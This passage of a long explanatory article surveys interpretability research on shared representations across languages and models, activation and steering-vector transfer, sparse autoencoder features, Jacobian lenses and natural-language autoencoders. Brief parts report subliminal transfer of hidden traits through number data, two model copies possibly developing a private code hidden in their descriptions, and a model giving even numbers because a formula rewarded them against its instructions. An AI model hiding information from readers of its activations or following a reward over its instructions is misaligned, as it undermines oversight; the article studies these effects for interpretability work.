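where S is the source language, T is the target language, and the scores come from the general knowledge test. For 18 languages, this explained 74% of the variation in quality for Llama 3.1 8B and 51% for Aya 23 8B. Adding the product of the two scores made almost no difference. This is a weak test, since a product of two scores can't represent a special closeness between, say, Spanish and Portuguese. When they instead gave each language its own effect as a source and as a target, the formula explained 93% and 88%, which leaves little room for anything specific to a pair. Even so, separate routines for each pair could produce this pattern if their quality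 depended on how much text in each language the model had learned from.

Their experiment with Xhosa, a language of southern Africa, is harder to explain that way. They trained models further either on paired Xhosa and English sentences or on ordinary Xhosa text mixed with some English, French and German. The second set contained no deliberate translations. Quality here is on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation:

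| Xhosa to English | Before | After ordinary text | After paired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| TinyAya 3B | 23.5 | 26.6 | 27.8 |

Ordinary, unpaired text produced 99% of the improvement in translation for Llama and 73% for TinyAya. If translation depended on a dedicated Xhosa-English routine, unpaired text should have helped much less. But both models could already translate some Xhosa, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they could have linked the two languages without any paired text in their original training.

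### A theory with a shared top and separate bottoms

Doshi and colleagues propose an explanation for why the middle layers are the most similar. They built pairs of artificial languages in which a hidden tree generates every sentence. Each tree starts with an abstract symbol, which a rule replaces with two more specific symbols. Other rules replace those, and so on down to the words. The two languages in each pair share the upper rules but have different lower rules and words.

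A small example shows how this works. Suppose both languages have the rules ORDER → DISH DRINK and BILL → DISH PRICE, which are equally common, but spell the parts differently:

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| DISH | "ka lo" or "ka mi" | "zu fe" or "zu ho" |
| DRINK | "ru ti" or "ru pe" | "ba ni" or "ba wo" |
| PRICE | "so da" or "so gi" | "ve xi" or "ve qu" |

The best way to predict the word after "ka lo" is to go up the tree and then down. On the way up, "ka lo" must be a DISH, so the sentence is equally likely to be an ORDER or a BILL. On the way down, the next part is equally likely to be a DRINK or a PRICE, so the next word is "ru" or "so", each with probability one half. In the second language, the prediction starts from "zu fe" and ends with "ba" or "ve", but the categories in between and their probabilities are exactly the same.

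The general method is called belief propagation. For a tree in which each symbol splits into two parts, it repeats two calculations:

up(parent) = sum over the parent's rules of up(first part) × up(second part)

down(second part) = sum over the rules containing it of down(parent) × up(first part)

Here "up" is the evidence from the words below a symbol, and "down" is the evidence from the rest of the sentence. At each step, the method rescales the numbers to add up to 1. In the example, up(DISH) is 1 and down(ORDER) is one half, so down(DRINK) is one half too.

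The theory assumes that successive layers of a network carry out successive steps of this method. If so, the first and last layers depend on the language, and the middle layers contain the shared beliefs. Even in the middle layers, the representations of different languages aren't identical, because the network has to keep some language-specific details to predict the right words later.

Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers, the usual design for language models, on sentences of 16 words from trees with four levels. To compare translations, they found each sentence's nearest neighbor in one language and checked how that neighbor ranked in the other:

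information imbalance = (2 / number of sentences) × average rank

This measure is close to 0 if the neighborhoods match and about 1 if they are unrelated. It was lowest in the middle layers, as the theory predicts, and OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern on English and Polish. Representations were more similar for languages that shared more levels of rules and for those with more training data. A linear function of the transformers' activations could predict the beliefs that the theory assigns to each layer, which is more direct evidence that the networks do something like belief propagation.

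Shared rules alone don't produce the peak in the middle, though. When the tree always had the same shape and the training data never mixed the languages, the transformers learned a shortcut that combined all the downward steps into one, and the similarity peaked near the end. The middle peak appeared when the researchers mixed the languages within sentences or let the shape of the tree vary. Real sentences vary in structure, so a middle peak is more plausible for them.

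### Similar neighborhoods in different directions

A model's representations of two languages can have the same neighborhoods but encode the same information along different directions, which makes them similar but not aligned. To test for alignment, Doshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify a shared hidden symbol from activations in one language, then applied it unchanged to the other.

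This worked only when the training data included mixed-language text. In each sentence, they replaced each language-specific part with its counterpart in the other language with probability ε. In the small example, this could produce "ka lo ba ni", a dish in the first language followed by a drink in the second. Training on such sentences favors representing a DISH the same way in both languages. Without mixing, the languages' representations became similar, but more training data never produced substantial alignment. The number of training sentences needed for alignment was roughly proportional to 1/ε, so half as much mixing required about twice as much data.

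Most of the experiments on real models test alignment, because they use vectors from one language in another without fitting a map. Averaging the vectors for "book" over five languages would hardly work if each language used its own directions. Real models must therefore get a signal that connects languages, but it doesn't have to be translated text. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that Finnish-English models developed shared representations in their middle layers with or without parallel data. Unlike the artificial languages, real languages share names, numbers and loanwords, which might connect them as mixed sentences do.

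The distinction matters for reading a model. A classifier fitted on English activations to detect requests for help with a crime could fail on a language that rarely appears alongside English, even if the model performs well in that language. Comparing neighborhoods wouldn't reveal this failure.

The theory also led to a new prediction. If each layer keeps old surface details and adds something more abstract, removing the old part should make languages look more alike. Doshi and colleagues used linear regression to predict each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, and kept only what the regression couldn't predict. In most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, this remainder was more similar across languages than the full activations were, for both English-Romanian and English-Polish sentence pairs. This supports the theory, although other theories in which layers gradually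 become more abstract might predict it too.

### Whether the models literally recover a hidden structure

Networks trained on artificial languages recovered information about the hidden tree that generated each sentence, although they learned only from the words. Their activations encoded the probabilities of the tree's hidden symbols, given the words so far. The directions that encode these probabilities may differ between languages.

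The tree is an assumption about real text. The theory also gives both languages identical upper rules, whereas human languages agree only loosely even on where everyday words such as "feather" belong. Real models seem to share simple concepts and some of the mechanisms for preserving meaning across languages, while keeping the choice of output language and a clear marker of the input language separate. A shared hierarchy would explain this, but so might other hidden structures.

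The shared structure also needn't consist of human concepts. I called one symbol DISH, but in the experiments the networks recovered arbitrary symbols with randomly drawn rules.

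## Whether one model can use another model's internal states

A multilingual model's layers learn to process concepts from all its languages. Separately trained models don't share this training, so their spaces can score well on every measure of similarity and still differ in some detail that one model's later layers depend on. A stricter test is to insert one model's activation into the other and check whether the second model behaves correctly.

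A simple version of this, called stitching, connects the early layers of one model to the late layers of another with a trained linear map. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes such a test on OPT, Pythia, Mistral and LLaMA models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Only some pairs predicted text almost as well as the original models, and stitching worked better between models of similar lineage. But stitching joins whole networks, so it can't show whether a particular concept has transferred from one model to the other.

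### Swapping France for Germany

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, moved single concepts from one model to another. In their example, the recipient model reads "The capital of Germany is" and answers "Berlin". They then copy another model's activation at the word "France", rotate and rescale it, and put it in place of the recipient's activation at "Germany". The recipient now answers "Paris".

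They chose this position because models seem to recall facts by a kind of lookup. The early and middle layers build a key at the last token of the subject, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer. Only the key comes from the donor, so the recipient should have to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights.

The map from the donor's key z_A to the recipient's space is

z_B = μ_B + s R (z_A - μ_A)

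where μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, R is the best rotation by the Procrustes method, and s is the recipient's overall spread divided by the donor's. Suppose the donor's average key is (1, 1) and its key for "France" is (2, 1). Subtracting the average leaves (1, 0). If R is a quarter turn to the left and s is 4, this becomes (0, 1) and then (0, 4). If the recipient's average key is (10, 0), the translated key is (10, 4).

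Cheng and colleagues tested 20 donor-recipient pairs from 12 models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They had 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair they used only the facts that both models could recall. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of these, chose the best layers on a separate set, and tested on subjects that appeared in neither. A swap counted as a success only if the recipient produced the donor's answer.

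The median success rate was 41%, with a range of 34% to 46%. Random rotations, shuffled pairs and other controls never exceeded 2.2%. Swapping in the recipient's own key for "France" had a median success rate of only 55%, perhaps because the words after "Germany" had already picked up information about it from earlier layers. A foreign key worked about three quarters as often as a native one, with a range of about 60% to 93% across individual pairs.

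Pairs of models from the same family didn't reliably do better. The highest success rate was from GLM-4-9B to Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different companies, while the rate between two sizes of Qwen2.5 was only 37% in one direction.

A key rotated from model A to B and then from B to C worked a median 99% as often as a key rotated directly from A to C. The researchers fitted the three rotations separately, so the two routes did not have to give matching results. We would expect them to match if all three models arranged the relevant part of the space in the same way.

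That part also seems to be fairly small. A rotation between the 256 strongest directions in each model kept a median 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. A rotation of 256 dimensions has about 33,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 8.4 million for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves much less room for a spurious match.

Recipient models store some facts that they fail to recall, which Cheng and colleagues call "dark memories". Rotated keys from a donor model recovered 18% of them. The researchers suggest that a model can fail to recall a fact because the key is poor, even though the fact is in its weights.

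In some of these successes, the recipient may have read out the donor's answer without looking anything up. In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the donor's activation at "France" might already contain something about Paris. One way to check would be to take the key from a sentence that doesn't mention capitals and see whether it also makes the recipient give France's language, currency and continent. The recipient would be using the donor's activation correctly either way, but if the key contained the answer, the experiment would be weaker evidence that the models share a concept of France.

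The experiment in *Plato's Key* is the best evidence so far that the activations of separately trained language models share a usable structure. But it covers only text models and well-known facts. It doesn't test whether models converge as they improve, whether image models share this structure, or whether the structure matches reality. Trask (2026) goes much too far in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* by treating the experiment as evidence that could undermine mainstream theories about AI safety, copyright and the demand for computer chips.

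### Why the best fit isn't the best translation

Cheng and colleagues also tried other maps and counted the pairs for which each was significantly better or worse than their rotation:

| Map | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| rotation after equalizing the spread in all directions | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
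| small neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| rotation with the scale that minimizes squared error | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Ridge regression fits any linear map, with a penalty on large weights. It usually did no better than a rotation, even though it has far more freedom. As the section on identifiability explains, predictions alone guarantee agreement only up to a linear map, which could stretch the space a lot. For these keys, the stretching seems mild enough to ignore.

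The scale matters more than one might expect. The scale that minimizes squared error is

s = c × (recipient's spread / donor's spread)

where c is the cosine similarity between all the rotated donor keys and all the recipient's keys, each set strung together into one long vector. If c is 0.6, the translated keys end up 40% too close to the recipient's average key. That is sensible for reducing the average error, since a cautious guess is never very wrong. But the average of France, Peru and Japan isn't a country, and the recipient can't look up its capital. Ridge regression pulls its output toward the average too, which would explain why it did much better after rescaling.

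### Paired facts and the missing unpaired test

All but one of these maps clearly need paired data. Both models process the same facts, and the fit uses the known correspondence between one model's key for "Peru" and the other's. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec without such pairs. The forum commenter who replied confidently in May 2025 called for somebody to try that on activations. No published test seems to have applied vec2vec, or Dar's simpler version, to the activations of two language models yet.

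The last row of the table may come closest to testing whether the map can be found without known pairs. "Wasserstein Procrustes" usually means a method that searches for the rotation and the pairing together, without known pairs to start from. If Cheng and colleagues use the name in this sense, then finding the map without pairs was significantly worse in 16 of 20 cases. In the other four, it may have worked about as well, or the difference may have been too small to detect. A poor result wouldn't prove that the spaces lack a findable match, because vec2vec often failed between text-embedding models that Dar's method later matched almost perfectly.

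The missing test hardly matters for reading a model, because researchers with access to two models can run both on the same text to collect pairs. It matters more for the claim that models recover a shared structure. A map fitted to pairs shows that the two models' arrangements of concepts can be matched, at least for the kinds of items used in the fit, but a map found without pairs would show that the arrangement is distinctive enough to identify each concept by its relations to the others.

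### States that match but don't work

Other experiments have been less successful. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, gave the same questions to two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each question required combining several facts from a passage. The researchers fitted a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's, and the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the right ones. Then they inserted the translated vectors into the larger model and counted how often its output contained the right answer:

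| What the larger model receives | Correct |
|---|---|
| its own activations, unchanged | 8.8% |
| a little of the translated activations, added to its own | 9.3% |
| a partial replacement | 4.9% |
| a full replacement | 0.3% |
| a full replacement, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| translated activations from the wrong question | 0.6% |

The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length hardly helped. Activations from the right question were barely more useful than activations from the wrong one.

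The cosine similarity of 0.97 may greatly overstate how good the translation is. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that averaged activations in models of this general design had cosine similarities of almost 1 for any two words. The cause was a single huge activation near the start of the text. As with the cosine similarities for vec2vec, a shared component like this can make a poor translation look good. But the map in *Plato's Key* subtracts the average first, which removes a large part of the shared component.

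The two experiments differ in other ways too. Zhang and Xin replaced activations along the prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues replaced only one, and errors at many positions could add up. Zhang and Xin also fixed the layer in advance, and their models could rarely answer the questions. The smaller model probably had little useful information to pass on, since giving its conclusions to the larger model as ordinary text didn't help either (8.3%). So the lack of improvement is unsurprising. The damage from a full replacement is more informative, because it shows that a mapping can fit well and still produce activations that a model can't use.

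Cárdenas Piepereit's own transfer test had one success and two failures. A small network translated one model's activation for a question into another model's space, and found the right counterpart among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time for all three pairs of models that predict the next token. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activation at the end of the otherwise empty prompt "Answer:" and checked whether the generated text was closest to the original question:

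| From → to | Right question | Control with a wrong question's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 23% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 0% | about 0% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 0% | about 0% |

Each pair had 30 trials, and the only successful pair had seven hits, which is barely statistically significant. Mistral does seem able to use another model's activations in some cases, since in *Plato's Key* a Mistral 7B model accepted keys from Llama 3.1 8B 34% of the time. Conveying a whole question with a single vector is much harder than replacing one country with another.

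In *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation*, Yang and Eshraghian (2025) translated vectors from Llama-2-7B and blended them into the last three layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct at a strength of 30%. In one example, Llama processed a detailed request to explain machine learning with examples from industry, while Mistral got only the words "machine learning". With Llama's translated vector blended in, Mistral's answer mentioned medical imaging and online shopping, which its ordinary answer had not.

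This is suggestive, but the study had only five pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged the outputs by hand. They don't report how often transfers succeeded or compare the results with those from a vector for the wrong request. The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 with the right ones, ranging from 0.39 for photosynthesis to 0.63 for machine learning. Translation from Llama to Mistral scored about twice as high as translation in the other direction. Yang and Eshraghian attribute this to Mistral's extra training to follow instructions, but with only one pair of models, any other difference between the two could be responsible.

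The results may be uneven partly because these experiments match one layer with one layer. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a translator that builds each layer of the target model from a weighted mixture of the source model's layers. In 42 ordered pairs of models, the weights roughly followed depth, with early layers matching early layers, but each target layer drew on several neighboring source layers. The right target activation was closest to the translation 81% to 85% of the time on average, compared with 69% to 76% when they matched layers by relative depth. The weights also change with the input, so the translator itself contributes to the match.

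They then tested whether such translations can help people read a model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on one model's activations, to detect when that model was about to give a false answer to a trivia question, then applied it without retraining to a second model's translated activations. Given one false and one correct answer, the transferred probe ranked them in the right order 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The person who replied confidently on the forum had hoped for this kind of tool, but a detector with this error rate wouldn't be of much practical use.

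### Moving a direction instead of a state

A steering vector should be easier to move than a full activation. It represents a change, so the recipient keeps its own activation and only shifts it. The formula from *Plato's Key* becomes simpler too. If we add a vector v to the donor's activation, the translated activation changes by

s R v

and both averages disappear. A direction that is slightly off may still work, because steering only has to make some outputs more likely than others.

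Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors between models of the same family using only the tables of token vectors that the models use to compute their predictions. They fitted a linear map from one model's table to the other's, using 100,000 tokens that both models have, and multiplied the steering vector by this map. For example, they moved a vector for short-sightedness between Llama 3 models and tested it with questions such as whether to take a million dollars today or a billion in a year.

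The transferred vectors mostly had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors. They were also close to words that made sense. After transfer from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one, the vector for short-sightedness was close to "simpler" and "immediate", while another, taken from a later layer and reversed, was close to "wait". Lee and colleagues report curves showing how behavior changes with the vector's strength, but no overall success rate. They saw similar effects when they used transferred vectors to make GPT-2 models less toxic.

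A map fitted to output vectors also works in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues explain that this is because each layer adds its results to a running sum, so part of what someone adds at an early layer is still there at the end, where it raises the probability of the matching tokens. Their method requires a shared tokenizer, and they assume that the models in each family learned from largely the same text.

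Steering also works across model families, according to *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which used a rotation to translate concept directions from a Gemma model into a Llama model. Averaged over layers, the translated directions scored 5.6 points lower than Llama's own on a measure of how well steering produced the intended concept. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) instead fits a linear map between the two models' vectors for the same texts. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used autoencoders to move steering vectors for safe behavior between models of different sizes.

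*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a comparison by Agarwal (2026) between steering a model with a direction translated from another model and steering it with its own. Over all 20 ordered pairs of five models, steering had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases with the translated direction and 68.0% with the model's own direction, against a baseline of 65.7%. The advantage of the translated directions was not statistically significant. Because the model's own direction beat the baseline by only about two points, we can't learn much from the experiment about how well translation preserves the effect of steering.

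### Whether the same features turn up everywhere

Most researchers who want to read activations use sparse autoencoders to split each activation vector into features, such as one for legal language or one for percent signs. If models share a space of meanings, their features might match as well.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a weaker version of this idea, that the features of different models are arranged in similar ways even if the individual features differ. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other that was active on the most similar tokens, and used RSA and a variant of canonical correlation analysis to compare the arrangements. In the middle layers of several pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models, the arrangements were much more similar than when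 features were paired at random.

Before measuring it, however, they dropped feature pairs that were mostly active on punctuation or blank space, and kept only pairs whose features shared at least one of their five most typical tokens. This filtering raised the scores considerably. The result therefore applies only to features with a recognizable counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features have a counterpart in the easiest case. They trained two autoencoders on the activations of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then compared features by two directions, the one that activates a feature and the one the feature adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave the same closest match in the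 other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

In Pythia 160M, the autoencoders shared 42% of about 33,000 features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, they shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

At least some of the unshared features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately where it would be active. Its closest match in the other autoencoder was active on fragments of mostly foreign words. The proportion of shared features also depends on the method. It was higher for smaller autoencoders and for those with an older design, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

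Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations even if few of their features match. Suppose a model's activations represent red cars, red wine and white wine. One autoencoder could have features for "red", "white", "car" and "wine", and the other could have one feature for each of the three combinations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders provide useful ways of dividing up a space, but that nobody should treat the result as a complete list of the features the model uses.

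A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that two models differ, because it could also be missing from a second autoencoder trained on the same model. Whole spaces are a better basis for comparison. McCann (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one model to another that differed only in its random start, and it did worse than always guessing the average activation. After a single fitted rotation, the same autoencoder accounted for 85% to 99% of the variation in Pythia models, according to *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the same finding. One set of features can thus serve both models.

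### Traits that don't cross over

Some of what a model has learned doesn't seem to carry over to other models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model further trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had removed any references to owls. The preference transferred mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same initial weights.

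*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations by roughly a fixed vector. When the researchers removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students no longer picked up the preference. Students trained on the original numbers developed a closely aligned vector, and adding that vector to a copy that had not been trained on the numbers produced the same preference. Students learned the direction even when it was random and had no meaning. In these experiments, the preference passed to the student only when the researchers trained a small set of added weights, not when they retrained the whole model.

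On this account, a vector for owls makes the model talk about owls, which any model's owl vector should do. It also changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, such as numbers, in ways that depend on that model's weights. To test this, Blank and colleagues steered each model with its own vector for each of ten traits. Steering made the model better at predicting numbers written by a copy of itself with the same trait, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

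This limits how literally we can take the idea that models differ only by a rotation. Suppose OLMo were Qwen with every activation rotated and every weight adjusted to match. It would then compute exactly the same probabilities, and its owl vector would help predict Qwen's numbers as well as Qwen's own vector does. It doesn't, so the models must differ by more than a rotation. Text gives models many reasons to agree on what a capital is, and the rotation in *Plato's Key* matches what the two models have in common about France. Nobody has shown that it also matches the accidental links between owls and numbers, which text gives models no reason to share.

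## From a shared vector space to words a person can read

Even if someone found a rotation that mapped every model's activations into one universal space, it would only turn an activation of 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 numbers. Translating a model's internal states into a shared space helps people understand them only if somebody has already worked out what the regions of that space represent. The forum's confident reply left out this problem.

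A simple way to label a region is to place known items in the space and use the nearest one as the label, as Jha and colleagues did with topic names for tweets. But some label is always nearest, even when none fits. A vector for a pattern found only in legal disclaimers, airline apologies and the last lines of recipes would still get a topic name, and nothing would show that the name was wrong.

### What makes a vector about dogs

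A brain state that becomes active whenever a person sees a dog also becomes active whenever a certain pattern of light reaches the eye, and perhaps when the person sees a horse in bad light. We can't tell from correlation alone whether the state means "dog", "dog-like pattern of light" or "dog, or horse in bad light". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies it to claims about shared representations. Measures such as CKA can show that two models organize their inputs in similar ways. But both models might have a state that is active for dogs and badly lit horses, and we couldn't tell from the similarity what to call it.

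One reply is that a state's content depends on what the system uses it for. If the state leads the person to whistle and throw a stick, it is about dogs, and it is mistaken when a horse activates it. Some philosophers derive these uses from evolution, which would leave out language models, but Nicholas Shea allows them to come from learning too. On Shea's view, we have to find out how later parts of a network use a vector before we can label it.

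Human words are a natural basis for such labels because people already understand them and producing them is all that a text-only language model does. Any state that affects the model's behavior must eventually change the probability of some token, so when we ask which words an activation leads to, we are asking how it is used as well as what it correlates with. This is only a partial solution, because a state that tracks an open bracket also changes token probabilities, but no everyday word describes it.

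### Reading an activation as a list of words

The logit lens, which several of the multilingual studies used, is the simplest method of this kind. It scores every token directly from a middle-layer activation h:

logit lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(h) )

Here W is the table of token vectors, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method assumes that a direction stands for the same thing in every layer. Because the layers add to a running sum, this is roughly true near the end of the network but less accurate in earlier layers.

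In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measurement. They calculated how a tiny change to an activation at one layer and position would change the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. Mathematicians call the matrix of these effects a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so they averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer:

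J = average of ( ∂h_final / ∂h )

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J h ) )

Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), and the later layers rotate everything by a quarter turn, so that "spider" ends up at (0, 1). If (1, 0) is the direction for "soup" in the last layer, the logit lens would read the middle activation as "soup". The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by J, which here is the quarter turn, and correctly reads "spider". Comparing two separately trained models poses much the same problem, but here both spaces are in one network and the map between them comes from the network's own weights. If J changes nothing, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens.

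In a question about legs, the activation for "spider" may raise the probability of "8". Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts mostly cancels such context-specific effects and leaves the activation's general tendency to lead to a given word.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with a hidden step like this one, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

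Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to identify the animal before it computes the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap would work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Cheng and colleagues didn't make this check when they moved France from one model into another. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps put the right answer first, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

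The lens can name only single-token concepts. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to put them together. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome the first limit with lenses that read out whole phrases.

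In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and learns a weight for each cluster, which mostly means dropping the bad ones. It finds hidden steps like "spider" more reliably and is still a single linear map per layer.

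### The part of an activation that a model can report

In the middle layers, only about 25 of the lens's word directions are active above chance at any position, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, which holds that a few contents become available for report and reasoning while most processing continues automatically.

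To find out what depends on the J-space, they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages that the text never named. They then swapped the direction for the true language with that of another. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
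| continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| say whether the passage changes language partway through | yes | yes |

The model evidently had a second source of information about the language, which the swap didn't affect. Line length gave a similar result. When the model only had to continue a text with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers didn't move the breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap changed the answer to 65.

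The small part inside the J-space also has most of the effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into this part, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to swap one concept for another. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest. Removing the ten strongest word directions at every position across a wide band of layers brought accuracy close to zero on two-step questions, but hardly changed it on multiple-choice questions or judgments of sentiment.

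This partly supports the claim that researchers can map internal states onto a space of human meanings. Some states line up with words, and these are the ones the model uses when it reasons in several steps or answers questions about what it has read. But most of the variation in an activation is outside these states. Some of that variation may be meaning that no single token names, so 10% is probably too low an estimate of what words could describe. Much of it seems to be low-level work, such as keeping track of grammar, which a map of meanings would leave out.

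### From activation to text and back

A list of words takes little compute to produce but is hard to interpret. A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations, can write whole sentences instead. It is hard to train because nobody has a set of correct descriptions for it to learn from.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by translating twice. They start with two copies of the model they want to read. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that text and has to produce the activation. Training makes the average squared error small:

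loss = average of | h - reconstruction(z) |²

To report how well this works, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 - loss / ( average of | h - average h |² )

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the variance explained is 1 - 0.3 = 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore began with ordinary training on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and wrote short summaries of what a model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This training alone explained 30% to 40%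 of the variance.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer generated several descriptions of the same activation and learned to favor those that led to better reconstructions, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. The variance explained rose to between 60% and 80%. The descriptions became somewhat less well written but remained readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by shuffling their points, rewording them or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. A code based on word order or particular English words wouldn't survive translation, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on the meaning of the text. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary language can express much of what an activation contains.

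However, a high score might mean only that the verbalizer has described the input well, without having found anything the model inferred from it. An activation depends on the text the model has just read, and the reconstructor is a copy of the original model's early and middle layers. If a description says "a children's poem about a rabbit, just after a line break", the reconstructor can produce a typical activation for such a text. Some descriptions even quote the original text.

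### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

A better test is whether changing the description changes what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme.

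They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". Then they reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions and took the difference Δ. They added this to the real activation, with a constant α to set the strength:

h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

If the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". But only about half the attempts succeeded, and some results were odd, such as a line about a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

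When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement did work in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. So in Opus 4.6, a reconstruction could be good enough to provide a direction but not to replace the original activation, much as with activations moved between models.

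The mouse experiment has another weakness. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector might just make mouse-related words more likely. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was supposed to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. A vector that only promoted the words in the edit probably wouldn't have done this, so the description seems to have captured something about how the model understood the situation. The tendency to give even numbers is fragile, though, and didn't appear when the researchers tried the same prompt on the public version of the model.

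### What the descriptions find and what they make up

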